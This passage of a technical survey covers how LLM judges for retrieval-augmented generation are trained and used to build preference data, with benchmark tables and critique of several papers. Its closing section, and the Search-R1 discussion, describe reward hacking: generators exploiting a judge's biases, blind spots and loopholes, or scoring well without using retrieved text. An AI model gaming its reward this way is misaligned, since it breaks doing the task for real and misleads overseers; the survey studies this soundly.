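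The best-known judges of this type are the SFR-Judge models, which have 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025, *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*) trained them on 680,000 examples, using three kinds of DPO pairs. The first kind contrasts two full critiques, each with its verdict, and the second contrasts two verdicts without critiques. The third reverses the task, so that the model has to work out what the judged answers looked like. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the models had the best results on 10 of 13 benchmarks. The largest scored 92.7% on RewardBench, the same as the judge that Yu and colleagues built with less than half the parameters and about 6% of the data.

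Other recipes differ mainly in who decides which verdict is right. For a baseline in *J4R* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 20 verdicts per example, and the team used known labels to separate the right ones from the wrong. When all 20 agreed, the team kept the example but trained the judge to give a verdict without reasoning. In *FairJudge* (2026), the chosen verdict comes from a stronger judge and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one. Without separate labels to check the stronger judge's verdicts, training also moves the student towards that judge's errors. The number of training methods has also grown. *JURIST* (2026) trains small judges of program code with DPO and three alternatives, including GRPO, which rewards individual verdicts that a program can check.

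### RAGferee, from search questions to a RAG judge

None of these judges was trained specifically on answers drawn from documents. Coman and colleagues built RAGferee to judge such answers, and used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, to label its training data.

They start from MS MARCO, a set of about 800,000 search questions, each with ten short passages and annotations marking which passages contribute to the answer. They drop the 38% of questions listed as having no answer, because refusing those is too easy. To create harder cases, they try to match each passage to a full document in a newer collection. If they cannot find a document for one of the contributing passages, they relabel the question as unanswerable. The generator then sees pages on the right subject with a crucial one missing, much like a real retriever's near misses. This rule is crude because if a question had two contributing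 passages and only one is missing, the other may still contain enough for an answer.

DeepSeek-V3 tidies the wording of the questions and sorts them by subject, difficulty, popularity and how quickly their answers go out of date. The team draws a balanced sample of 50,000 from about 500,000 questions, and 5,000 of the sampled questions are unanswerable. Models from seven families, including Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, write the answers. DeepSeek-V3 then labels whether each answer refuses appropriately, whether it addresses the question, and whether the documents support it.

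Fixed rules turn these labels into pairs. For an answerable question, the chosen answer must address the question and be supported by the documents. The rejected answer either fails to address the question or addresses it with unsupported claims. For an unanswerable question, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one tries to answer. The team balances the pairs across the models that wrote them, so that a judge cannot score well by recognising one model's style. This leaves 5,000 pairs, a tenth of them on unanswerable questions. The judges are scalar reward models trained on 4,000 of these pairs, and they return scores quickly enough for online training.

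The four RAGferee judges, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, score between 70.0% and 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. The best scalar baseline, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on 80,000 general pairs, scores 59.7%. Training on just 1,000 RAGferee pairs was enough to beat every earlier model, though the comparison with generative judges is inexact because random guessing would give them a lower score.

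Most of the gain comes from refusals. On pairs where refusing was right, the scalar baselines scored 8.0% to 31.2% and the RAGferee judges scored 66.4% to 82.8%, with no loss of accuracy where answering was right. Only about 400 of the training pairs concerned unanswerable questions, so it took little data to correct the earlier judges' preference for invented answers over refusals. That preference probably persisted because general preference data contains few examples of a refusal being the better answer.

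The labels also explain why the RAGferee judges are weaker on completeness of summaries, where they score 62.9% to 66.9%, against 69.7% to 72.9% for the general scalar models. No rule in RAGferee favours a fuller answer over a thinner one, and the training data contains no summaries. The judges' strength on conciseness is harder to explain, because the rules do not mention that either. On conciseness in question answering, they score at least 71.4%, against 52.5% for the best baseline. The judges may have learned to prefer shorter answers, which would help with conciseness and hurt completeness, but Coman and colleagues did not test this.

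When the team trained the same models without the documents, scores fell to between 52.3% and 56.9%, about the level of the general reward models. Coman and colleagues conclude that a judge has to see the documents in training. But the experiment also dropped the document-support label when choosing pairs, so part of the fall may come from worse pairs rather than the missing documents.

Nobody compared DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgments, so if DeepSeek-V3 tends to accept a certain kind of unsupported claim, the RAGferee judges have probably learned to accept it too. Coman and colleagues also did not train a generator against the judges, and accuracy on fixed pairs is weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable once a generator adapts to it.

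They also trained generative versions that output only the letter of the better answer, and these scored 46.8% to 53.9%. Coman and colleagues consider them much less effective than the scalar versions, but the scoring may exaggerate the gap, because a generative judge has to pick the better answer in both orders. If its errors in the two orders were independent, a judge that was right in 73% of single comparisons would score about 53%.

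### Synthetic errors and a human sample

If developers create the errors themselves, they know the right label without asking anyone. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023), an early system for evaluating RAG, built its judges this way. A language model read passages from the document collection and wrote a question and answer for each. The team kept a question only if searching the collection with it returned the passage it was written from as the top result. For bad examples, they paired questions with answers to other questions, or had the model write an answer that contradicted the passage. They then trained three small classifiers, each with about 300 million parameters, to decide whether a passage is relevant to the question, whether an answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer addresses the question.

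Planted errors are usually easier to spot than real ones, because a direct contradiction is more obvious than a plausible detail that no passage mentions. ARES therefore adds a sample of 150 to 300 human labels and uses a statistical method, prediction-powered inference, to correct the classifiers' scores. In its simplest form, the method subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labelled sample from its overall score. Suppose the judge labels 80% of a system's answers faithful. On 200 answers that people have also labelled, the judge labels 82% faithful and people label 77% faithful. The judge overestimates by five points, so the corrected estimate is 75%, with a margin of error that depends on both samples.

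This corrects the average but doesn't change any individual verdict. In a test on dialogue answers, ARES estimated that 47.8% were faithful, when the true figure was 45.8%. Yet the judge was right about only 62.5% of the individual answers, and always giving the more common verdict would have been right for about 54%. An accurate average is enough to compare two RAG systems, but preference training uses the individual verdicts, and knowing that a judge's average is five points too high doesn't show which of its labels are wrong.

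### Labels from the judge's own agreement

Liu and colleagues wanted to train a judge without new human labels or a stronger model. A judge's verdict often changes with the wording of its instructions, so their method, ConsJudge, compares the verdicts given under different wordings. It treats the verdict that agrees best with the others as good and the one that agrees least as bad.

The judge assesses responses on four criteria. *Hallucination* covers statements that contradict the reference answer, *completeness* is how much of the reference answer the response includes, *coherence* is the response's logic and fluency, and *semantic consistency* is whether the response means the same as the reference answer. The judge receives the reference answer but not the retrieved documents, so it assesses correctness, not faithfulness to those documents.

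The criteria go into eight prompts. Four use one criterion each, two combine a pair, one combines three and one combines all four. For each of about 74,000 training questions, four models write one answer each. The judge then reads the question, the reference answer and the four responses under each prompt, explains its reasoning, and names the best and the worst response. This gives eight written verdicts. An embedding model turns each one into a vector, and the cosine between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. The consistency score of verdict $i$ is its average similarity to all $k$ verdicts:

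$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of verdict $i$. The sum includes the verdict's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and so does not affect the ranking.

Take three verdicts instead of eight. The first two are very alike, with a cosine of 0.9. The third has a cosine of 0.6 with the first and 0.5 with the second. The scores are

$$S_1 = \frac{1+0.9+0.6}{3} \approx 0.833, \qquad S_2 = \frac{0.9+1+0.5}{3} = 0.800, \qquad S_3 = \frac{0.6+0.5+1}{3} = 0.700$$

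The first verdict becomes the chosen one and the third the rejected one, and the judge trains on this pair with DPO.

Now suppose the third verdict was right. The first two might be in favour of a long, fluent response, and the third against it because it gets a date wrong. The scores stay the same, because they depend only on how similar the texts are. DPO then makes the judge more likely to miss such errors. The procedure cannot detect this because it uses no outside labels.

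### When agreement indicates accuracy

The argument for using agreement is that correct verdicts should resemble each other more than mistaken ones do, because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. The argument fails if errors are as alike as correct verdicts.

Suppose a judge evaluates the same four responses eight times and picks the best one three times. If its other five votes split two, two and one among the remaining responses, the best response still gets the most votes. If all five go to a wrong response because it is the longest, that response wins instead. Taking the most common verdict can therefore help a weak judge whose errors are random, but it makes a judge with a systematic bias more biased.

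The eight verdicts probably contain similar errors, because the same model writes them all about the same four responses. A bias towards longer responses, or a factual error learned in earlier training, can affect every verdict. The eight prompts also overlap, with hallucination, completeness and semantic consistency each appearing in four of them and coherence in three. Earlier results from ContextualJudgeBench also suggest that errors will be similar, since taking the most common of ten verdicts from one judge did little to improve its accuracy.

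Text similarity adds another problem because two verdicts can use nearly the same words but name different winners, or name the same winner for different reasons. The embedding model may select the verdict with the most typical phrasing. Liu and colleagues list the quality of the similarity measure as a limitation.

Their experiments give the method modest support. They had judges pick the best of several sampled answers and measured how often the pick was correct across three question sets. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, ConsJudge reached 52.34%, against 50.47% when the team chose the training pairs at random. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the gap almost disappeared, at 53.61% against 53.29%. Removing the reference answer from the judge's input lowered accuracy far more, by 11.3 points for the smaller judge and 7.1 for the larger. Agreement seems to carry some information about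 accuracy, but most of this judge's ability to choose well depends on seeing the reference answer.

On 200 questions, the trained judge also agreed with people about as well as GLM-4-plus, a much stronger model. This is better evidence that the judge improved than its greater consistency across prompts, because the training rewarded consistency. Liu and colleagues also report that generators trained on the judge's choices improved.

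One of their examples shows the method working, and another may show it failing. In an arithmetic question whose reference answer is option C, two responses name option C but reason wrongly, while another works out the right number without naming the option. Only the trained judge chose the correct calculation. For the anthrax question, where the reference answer is only the name of the bacterium, the untrained judge chose the response that lists lethal factor, edema factor and an antiphagocytic factor. The trained judge chose one that describes virulence factors as proteins made by *Bacillus anthracis* without naming any. Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement, but it looks more like the judge followed a bad reference answer, since the chosen response contains the reference and does not answer the question.

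### Whether fine-tuned judges generalise

A fine-tuned judge is useful for RAG training only if it can handle questions, documents and answers that differ from its training examples. The best-known negative result comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which tested four open judges of up to 13 billion parameters on tasks outside their training. Each judge had come close to GPT-4 on its own test set.

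Prometheus, which had learned to grade single answers, picked the right one of two answers only 24.6% of the time when asked to compare them, and 54.2% when it graded each separately. On pairs where the wrong answer was more fluent or longer, the four judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%. Guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4 scored at least 64.2%. The four judges' results hardly changed when the prompt asked them to look specifically for invented facts instead of giving the original general instructions. A RAG developer who asks such a judge to check faithfulness may therefore get a verdict on general quality instead.

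Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. They used the same data to train a small classifier that cannot write text, and it came close to the generative judges or beat them on three of the four test sets. On the data they examined in detail, the differently built judges agreed with each other far more than with GPT-4. What the judges learned seems to depend more on their training set than on the underlying model.

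Those judges date from 2023, and newer ones do better. SFR-Judge handles comparisons, single ratings and yes-or-no classification in one model, but it was trained on all three, so this shows breadth more than transfer to new tasks. Fine-tuning a judge also doesn't have to destroy its general abilities. Yu and colleagues mixed general chat data with judging data at a ratio of one to four, and their judge still performed about as well in ordinary conversation as a standard chat model of the same size.

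ContextualJudgeBench allows a more direct test because it includes both Llama 3.1 and several judges built on it. Each judge in the table compares two answers in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. Coman and colleagues list the figures, in per cent.

| Judge | Answering is right | Refusing is right | All eight subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.0 | 43.2 | 29.7 |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 60.8 | 12.0 | 32.4 |
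| SFR-Judge, 8B | 70.8 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 59.6 | 48.0 | 43.4 |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B | 50.0 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| SFR-Judge, 70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 51.4 |

General judge training carries over to judging answers based on documents on average, since three of the four fine-tuned judges beat the model they started from. But all four became worse at recognising when a refusal is right. Someone who chose SFR-Judge over plain Llama only for its higher score in the last column would get a judge more likely to reward invented answers.

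On RAG-RewardBench, the RAGferee judges, which were trained on RAG data, score only 59.2% to 63.1%, while the general scalar models reach 67.3% to 74.1%. Coman and colleagues attribute the gap to the benchmark. When they removed the documents from it, the general models lost only about four points and the RAGferee judges improved, which suggests that many of its labels depend little on what the documents contain. That explanation is reasonable, but the gap could also arise because the RAGferee judges learned DeepSeek-V3's criteria on one set of search questions, and the four models that labelled the benchmark applied different criteria. Comparing both sets of labels with human judgments would help distinguish between these explanations.

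Tests of the ARES classifiers give a rough idea of how far a judge's inputs can differ from its training data. The classifiers still ranked RAG systems well when the type of question or document changed. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured ranking accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the true order, and counted anything above 0.9 as a success. Tau fell to 0.33 when they moved the classifiers from English to other languages, to 0.28 for program code, and to 0.38 for extracting names and facts. In those cases, developers need to retrain the judge on passages and example questions from the new domain.

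## How judgments become chosen and rejected answers, and what training on them gains

To turn a judge's verdicts into training data, developers decide which answers the judge reads, how it compares them and which verdicts to keep. Two teams using the same judge can therefore train quite different generators.

### From sampled answers to preference pairs

The procedure has five steps, with several options at each.

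1. Sample several answers to each question. Liu and colleagues had the generator write four, two with the top five retrieved documents in the prompt and two from the question alone. Answers written without documents add variety, but they are also a likely source of claims that no document supports. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Reward*, instead drew two answers to each question from a pool of 12 models. That gives a wider range of quality, but some of the mistakes may be ones the generator would never make, and training on those teaches it little.

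2. Have the judge assess the answers. Scoring five answers singly takes five calls and gives numbers that developers can compare with a threshold, but the judge may miss small differences between answers it never reads side by side. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 20 calls. Putting all the answers in one prompt takes a single call, and Liu and colleagues do this with their four. A list lets the judge compare everything at once, but it also has more positions that the judge could be biased towards, so developers should shuffle it.

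3. Pick the pair. Liu and colleagues take the best answer as chosen and the worst as rejected. A judge is less likely to be wrong about a large difference than a small one, so these labels should be fairly reliable. Pairing the best answer with a close runner-up teaches finer distinctions, at the price of more wrong labels.

4. Filter the pairs. Developers remove pairs with doubtful labels, and pairs that would teach the generator something unintended, such as writing longer answers.

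5. Train the generator. Liu and colleagues use DPO, which learns from both answers in a pair. Zhang and colleagues keep only the best answer and fine-tune the generator to imitate it. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, do without fixed pairs and use a judge's verdicts as part of the reward in online reinforcement learning.

The procedure also works for decisions other than the final answer. *PrefRAG* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it to train a model to decide whether documents from a local collection were sufficient or whether it should search the web. A small model, GLM4-9B-chat, wrote several candidate decisions with reasons, and the stronger GLM4-Plus picked a good one and a bad one, producing 4,000 training examples.

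### One question with five candidates

Suppose the generator writes five answers to the anthrax question, given one retrieved passage on the three parts of the toxin and one on the capsule.

- A is faithful and complete: "A toxin with three parts (protective antigen, lethal factor and edema factor), and a capsule that shields the bacterium from immune cells."
- B is true but partly unsupported: "A three-part toxin and a capsule, whose genes sit on two plasmids, pXO1 and pXO2." Plasmids are small rings of DNA, and neither passage mentions them.
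- C is fluent but false: "Anthrax bacteria have no capsule and rely on a single toxin, which paralyses the muscles."
- D is a needless refusal: "The documents do not say what makes anthrax virulent."
- E is long and padded. It contains everything in A, then repeats it in other words and summarises both passages.

The table shows which pair the best-and-worst rule produces under four sets of priorities.

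| The judge's priorities | Chosen | Rejected | What the pair mainly teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether refusing was right, then faithfulness, completeness and conciseness | A | D | Answer when the documents allow it |
| Agreement with a good reference answer, without reading the documents | A, B or E | C | Avoid false claims, but not unsupported ones |
| No unsupported claims, with ties going to the shorter answer | D | C | Refuse when in doubt |
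| Amount of detail | E | D | Write more |

The first judge ranks all five answers sensibly, but its pair teaches the generator almost nothing about faithfulness, because A and D differ mainly in whether they answer at all. Five answers form ten pairs, and the best-and-worst rule uses only one. The pair that would discourage the generator from adding facts from memory is A over B, but none of the four judges produces it. The legal data of Franzone and colleagues has a similar imbalance, because their order of criteria also put refusals first. Developers who want to teach faithfulness could have the judge pick the best answer that fails on faithfulness as the rejected one.

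The two answers in a pair also differ in more ways than those the judge was assessing. E is longer, more repetitive and more informative than D, and DPO can lower its loss by making any of these features more likely. Only a large set of varied pairs or a careful filter can separate these features.

### What the filters remove

The first common filter keeps a pair only if the judge picks the same answer in both orders. It misses every error the judge makes in both orders. On ContextualJudgeBench, with OpenAI's o1 as the judge, the filter would discard 13% of the pairs and raise the share of correct labels only from about 62% to about 64%. With OffsetBias as the judge, it would discard about 40% and raise the share from about 53% to 55%. These benchmark pairs are hard by design, so the filter may do better on pairs with a clear winner.

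Judges that return scores allow a second filter, a minimum gap between the two answers' scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of two points means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring answer is better. Requiring that gap would therefore remove many doubtful labels if the scores are well calibrated, but they are not where a judge has a blind spot. The Skywork reward model, for example, usually scored invented answers above honest refusals, and a gap filter keeps such errors whenever the two scores are far apart. The filter also tends to keep easy pairs, such as A over C, and discard subtle ones, such as A over B.

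Neither filter checks that the chosen answer is good, so if all five candidates are bad, the least bad one is still chosen. A minimum score prevents this. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, a technical report on a Japanese general-purpose model, apply a strict version to their supervised fine-tuning data. A judge rates each response from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and they keep only responses with full marks on all five. Between 54% and 72% of responses to 50,000 maths prompts passed this and two simpler filters, depending on how much reasoning the team requested. A RAG developer copying this rule would want to reconsider the detail score, which could penalise a short but complete answer.

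The last filter limits the difference in length between the two answers, for example by dropping any pair in which one is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This stops the generator from learning that longer answers are better. But in the legal data, the unsupported answers were on average more than eight times as long as the refusals preferred to them, so a limit of 1.5 would remove most of the examples that teach when to refuse. It would also remove many of the pairs that teach conciseness, in which the worse answer is meant to be longer. Developers who use a length limit should probably exempt these two kinds of pair.

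### Pairs from reference answers, without a judge's preference

If a dataset has short reference answers, developers can check candidates against them instead of using a judge. *RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) has the generator answer each question once from memory and once with the retrieved documents, and keeps only the questions for which exactly one answer is right. If the answer with documents is right and the documents contain the reference answer, training on the pair teaches the generator to use the documents. If the answer from memory is right, the documents probably misled the generator, and training on the pair teaches it to resist them.

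The two answers come from different prompts, which causes a problem for DPO. The term $Z(x)$ cancels only when both answers have the same prompt. Yan and colleagues get around this by treating the documents as part of what the model produces, so that the leftover term depends on the question alone. Their loss for one pair is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)] \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\,\Delta(D)\Big)$$

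The first part is the DPO loss given earlier, with the documents in the prompt for both answers. $\Delta(D)$ is the log-ratio of the documents' text given the question, and $|D|$ is their length, which keeps long documents from outweighing the answers. The sign is plus when the answer with documents is right and minus when the answer from memory is right. Training therefore makes the documents' text more likely after questions where it helped and less likely where it misled. Yan and colleagues intend this as a built-in estimate of whether the documents are useful.

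The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-2-7B on four question sets. Supervised fine-tuning used questions where the model's memory conflicted with the retrieved documents, and both DPO and RPO started from the fine-tuned model.

| Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 |
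| DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 |
| RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 |

The gain on Natural Questions is by far the largest, but that is the only dataset Yan and colleagues trained on. The smaller gains on other datasets are better evidence that the training generalises. On a version of PopQA in which every retrieved document was wrong, accuracy was 18.6% without training, 19.3% with DPO and 23.5% with RPO. RPO's extra term therefore seems to help the generator disregard bad documents, though the generator still fails on most of these questions.

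*Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds similar pairs but uses them to train a model to choose between its own two answers. GPT-3.5 answered 11,756 questions with and without documents, explained each answer, and then checked both against the reference. This left 3,756 questions with one right and one wrong answer. A model still does the checking, but comparing a short answer with a reference is much easier than judging which of two long answers is better. Adding answers to similar questions as further wrong answers brought the total to 21,928 pairs.

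After DPO on these pairs, Mistral-7B wrote one answer from memory and one from documents, then chose between them. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 67.0%, against 59.8% for ordinary RAG. Letting the untrained model choose gave 62.8%, so more than half of the gain came from the training. On Natural Questions the trained model reached 53.6%, against 51.0% for ordinary RAG. Each test had only 500 questions, so each figure is uncertain by about four points either way, and the gain on Natural Questions could be chance. Weng and colleagues examined 100 of the trained model's errors on TriviaQA. In 51 of them, neither the model's memory nor the documents contained enough to answer the question. The model had a right answer but selected the wrong one in only 12.

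Pairs of this kind have a narrower purpose than pairs from a judge. When the model's memory was right and the documents were wrong, the documents do not support the chosen answer. That suits a trivia system but works against faithfulness. Both teams also discard every question on which the two answers are equally right or equally wrong, so the generator cannot learn from the remaining pairs how to make a correct answer more complete, or when to refuse.

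### Which reward trained the better generator

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly by training generators on about 20,800 questions from seven datasets and changing only the method that picked the best and worst answers. One method used string metrics, either ROUGE-L or a check for the reference answer. The other three each used a Llama-3-8B judge: one untuned, one trained to imitate GLM-4-plus, and one trained with ConsJudge, which uses agreement among the judge's own verdicts. The judges read the reference answer but not the documents.

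They tested the generators on six sets of questions and dialogues. Only one, MS MARCO, came from a dataset also used to train the generators. They used string matching to score four of the sets and GLM-4-plus to score the two with longer answers, including MS MARCO. The table shows average scores for a Llama-3-8B generator.

| What picked the pairs | Four string-scored sets | Two model-scored sets | All six |
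|---|---|---|---|
| String metrics | 53.6 | 83.7 | 63.63 |
| Untuned judge | 51.3 | 88.2 | 63.63 |
| Judge that imitates GLM-4-plus | 52.4 | 87.7 | 64.20 |
| ConsJudge | 54.3 | 88.6 | 65.69 |

Training on string metrics and training on the untuned judge's choices tied at 63.63, but string metrics produced the better generator on short answers and the untuned judge produced the better one on long answers. ConsJudge did better than either on both kinds of answer. Almost four fifths of its advantage over string metrics comes from the two sets that GLM-4-plus scored, while nearly all of its advantage over the untuned judge comes from the short-answer sets. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have corrected the judge's choices on short factual questions.

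The gains were smaller for MiniCPM, a generator with 2.4 billion parameters. Its average rose from 59.99 with string metrics to 60.84 with the untuned Llama judge and 61.04 with ConsJudge. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the average was 60.72 untuned and 61.49 with ConsJudge. The judges that imitated GLM-4-plus, a stronger model, did slightly worse than the untuned ones in both cases.

Liu and colleagues report neither error margins nor repeated training runs. A rough calculation from the number of test questions gives a margin of about 0.8 points either way for each six-set average. The Llama generator's 2.1-point gain is therefore probably more than luck in the choice of questions, but MiniCPM's 0.2-point gain is indistinguishable from zero. Training the same generator twice can also give different scores, which would widen these margins. The comparison includes no untrained generator,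 so it can rank the four ways of picking pairs but does not show how much training on any of them adds.

### How far the judge depends on the reference

ConsJudge picked correct answers much less often when its prompt lacked the reference answer. Liu and colleagues also tested it with only the question left out. The figures are the percentage of its picks from MiniCPM's sampled answers that were correct, on three question sets.

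| The judge's prompt | Llama-3-8B judge | Qwen2.5-14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52.34 | 53.61 |
| Without the question | 49.67 | 53.10 |
| Without the reference answer | 41.07 | 46.56 |

The larger judge chose almost as well without seeing the question. On these datasets, it mostly finds the answer that best matches the reference. This is useful, and the comparison above suggests that it works better than string matching, because the judge can recognise a correct answer in different words. But a developer needs a different skill for real users' questions, which arrive without reference answers.

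The experiment probably understates how well a judge could do without a reference. Liu and colleagues removed the reference from a judge that had always had one in training, and did not supply the retrieved documents instead. A judge trained to check answers against documents would not have to rely only on its own knowledge. Larger models also seem to have more knowledge to use when the reference is missing, since the larger Qwen judge lost less accuracy than the Llama judge.

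### When the reference is wrong

A judge that relies on reference answers also inherits their mistakes. On the anthrax question, the ConsJudge-trained judge chose a vague answer over "lethal factor, edema factor and antiphagocytic factor". The chosen answer names no factors but contains the reference answer, "Bacillus anthracis".

In standard microbiology, the main virulence factors of anthrax are its three-part toxin and its capsule. The list covers all of these except protective antigen, one of the toxin's parts. "Antiphagocytic factor" refers to the capsule, which stops immune cells from engulfing the bacterium.

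Liu and colleagues nonetheless count the list as the wrong choice. They explain that the untuned judge picked the list because it prioritised factual correctness. The trained judge cited semantic consistency, completeness and coherence in picking the vague answer. The instructions define semantic consistency and completeness by comparison with the reference, so the trained judge followed the instructions reasonably well and still chose the less useful answer.

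In a training set, this verdict would become a pair with the vague answer as the chosen answer. If the judge also ranked the list of factors last, DPO would make the generator less likely to give the information the user asked for. Filters would not help much, because the vague answer does match the reference better, and the judge could prefer it confidently whichever answer came first. Training a judge to follow references more closely would make such errors more common, although it improves the labels wherever the reference is good.

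One example cannot show how common such references are, and Liu and colleagues do not estimate their frequency. Developers can check for them before training by asking a model whether each reference answers its question, given the retrieved documents. A passage that lists the toxin's parts would be enough to expose this one.

### A reward model trained on documents and tested by people

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by not using reference answers. Their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares two answers on whether each stays within the documents, covers their content, avoids unnecessary length and, for questions, refers to its sources. It then gives an overall preference, with more weight on the first two criteria, so an answer with no invented claims can win even if it is somewhat wordy.

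This produced 35,000 pairs, of which only 11,000 concern questions with web passages. The rest come from two related tasks, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising news articles.

Zhang and colleagues had o3-mini recheck 1,000 of its earlier verdicts, and it confirmed 97.3% of them. This is weak evidence that the labels are good, because the model could see its previous verdicts and could repeat the same mistakes. They got more informative evidence from people, who judged 300 pairs by the same criteria and agreed with o3-mini on 81% of them, so roughly one label in five differs from what a person would have chosen.

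The team then trained a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters on these pairs. It agreed with o3-mini on 84.3% of new pairs, while the best of ten existing reward models agreed on 75.9%. Part of this lead may come from learning o3-mini's particular preferences, since o3-mini labelled both the training and test pairs. The Skywork reward model, which did badly on refusals in ContextualJudgeBench, had the lowest agreement, at 68.7%.

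Zhang and colleagues trained the generators with a method called RAFT. The generator writes 16 answers to each prompt, then trains to imitate the one the reward model scores highest. They call this reinforcement learning, though the generator learns nothing from the other 15 answers. After one round, they compared each trained generator's answers with those it wrote before training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each evaluator preferred the trained version of Mistral-7B, where 50 would mean no change.

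| Evaluator | Web questions | Restaurants | News summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 64.2 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| o3-mini | 61.2 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 68.4 |
| People | 62.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |

A smaller generator, Llama-3.2-3B, improved by similar amounts according to the reward model and o3-mini, but people did not evaluate it.

The human result is the most valuable one, because no human judgments went into the training signal. People preferred the trained version in an average of 66% of 150 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 7.6 points either way, so the improvement is very unlikely to be chance. On web questions, which are the closest to ordinary RAG, they preferred it in 31 of 50 comparisons, too few to rule out chance. On restaurants, o3-mini's preference rate for the trained version was ten points higher than people's, but with 50 human comparisons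 this gap could also be chance.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

The rewards above apply to finished answers. Some newer systems search several times, write out their reasoning between searches, and can reach a correct answer without using much of what they found. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens in Search-R1, a system trained by reinforcement learning to produce correct final answers. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the reasoning after each retrieved text made proper use of it. Claude judged that it did in 68.5% of cases on Natural Questions and 56.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

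Another version of Search-R1 also received a reward for following the required output format. Its answers were about as accurate on both question sets, but the share of reasoning that made proper use of the text fell to about 24%. Zhou and colleagues found that it often ran one search after another without discussing what it had retrieved, which a reward for correct answers does not discourage.

Their remedy, VERITAS, adds two terms to the reward:

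$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{use}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

$R_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{use}}$ comes from a judge that checks whether the reasoning properly uses the retrieved text. $R_{\text{answer}}$ comes from a simple string comparison that checks whether the final answer appears in the reasoning just before it. Calling a large commercial model at every step would have been too slow and expensive, so the team fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This judge agreed with Claude on 89.9% of new cases, and with one of the researchers on 91 of 100.

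Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter generator with PPO and tested it on seven question sets. The table shows average percentages for the most accurate version, which had only the first two terms.

| Reward | Correct answers | Proper use of retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1 | 60.8 |
| With the judge from the start | 43.3 | 76.6 |
| With the judge after the first pass through the data | 44.7 | 69.7 |

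The gain in accuracy is small but seems real. Accuracy rose on all seven sets, and three repeated runs averaged 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%. The gain in faithfulness is larger but less certain, because the judge that supplied the reward also scored faithfulness.

The results for individual question sets only weakly support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers. On Natural Questions, the faithfulness score rose by 17 points but accuracy rose by less than one. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy rose by about four points, the most of any set, while the faithfulness score barely changed, from 34.9% to 35.4%. The judge's reward may have improved accuracy in some other way, for instance by changing how the generator searches.

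Including the judge's verdicts in the reward from the start of training raised the faithfulness score most, but removed almost all of the gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues think that the generator settled too early on reasoning that the judge scored highly and explored fewer ways of finding the answer. They therefore rewarded only correct answers for the first pass through the data, then phased in the judge's reward over the next half pass. Even then, accuracy fell when they raised the weights on the judge's verdicts above 0.05, about a twentieth of the weight of a correct answer.

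## How training finds and amplifies a judge's errors

Training moves a generator towards answers that its judge scores highly, and those answers are better only if quality is what raised the score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

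Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $B$ is the effect of the judge's systematic errors, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Training has gone wrong when $B$ keeps rising while $r_{\text{true}}$ stalls or falls, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

*Noise* is error that follows no pattern, as when a judge scores the same answer 7 on one reading and 6 on the next. Systematic errors take three forms. A *bias* is a preference for some feature, such as length, that slightly shifts the scores of many answers. A *blind spot* is a kind of question or answer that the judge systematically gets wrong, such as questions that the documents do not settle. A *loophole* is a pattern of output that the judge accepts even though the answer is bad. These forms overlap, since a bias towards length becomes a loophole when padding alone can get a bad answer accepted.

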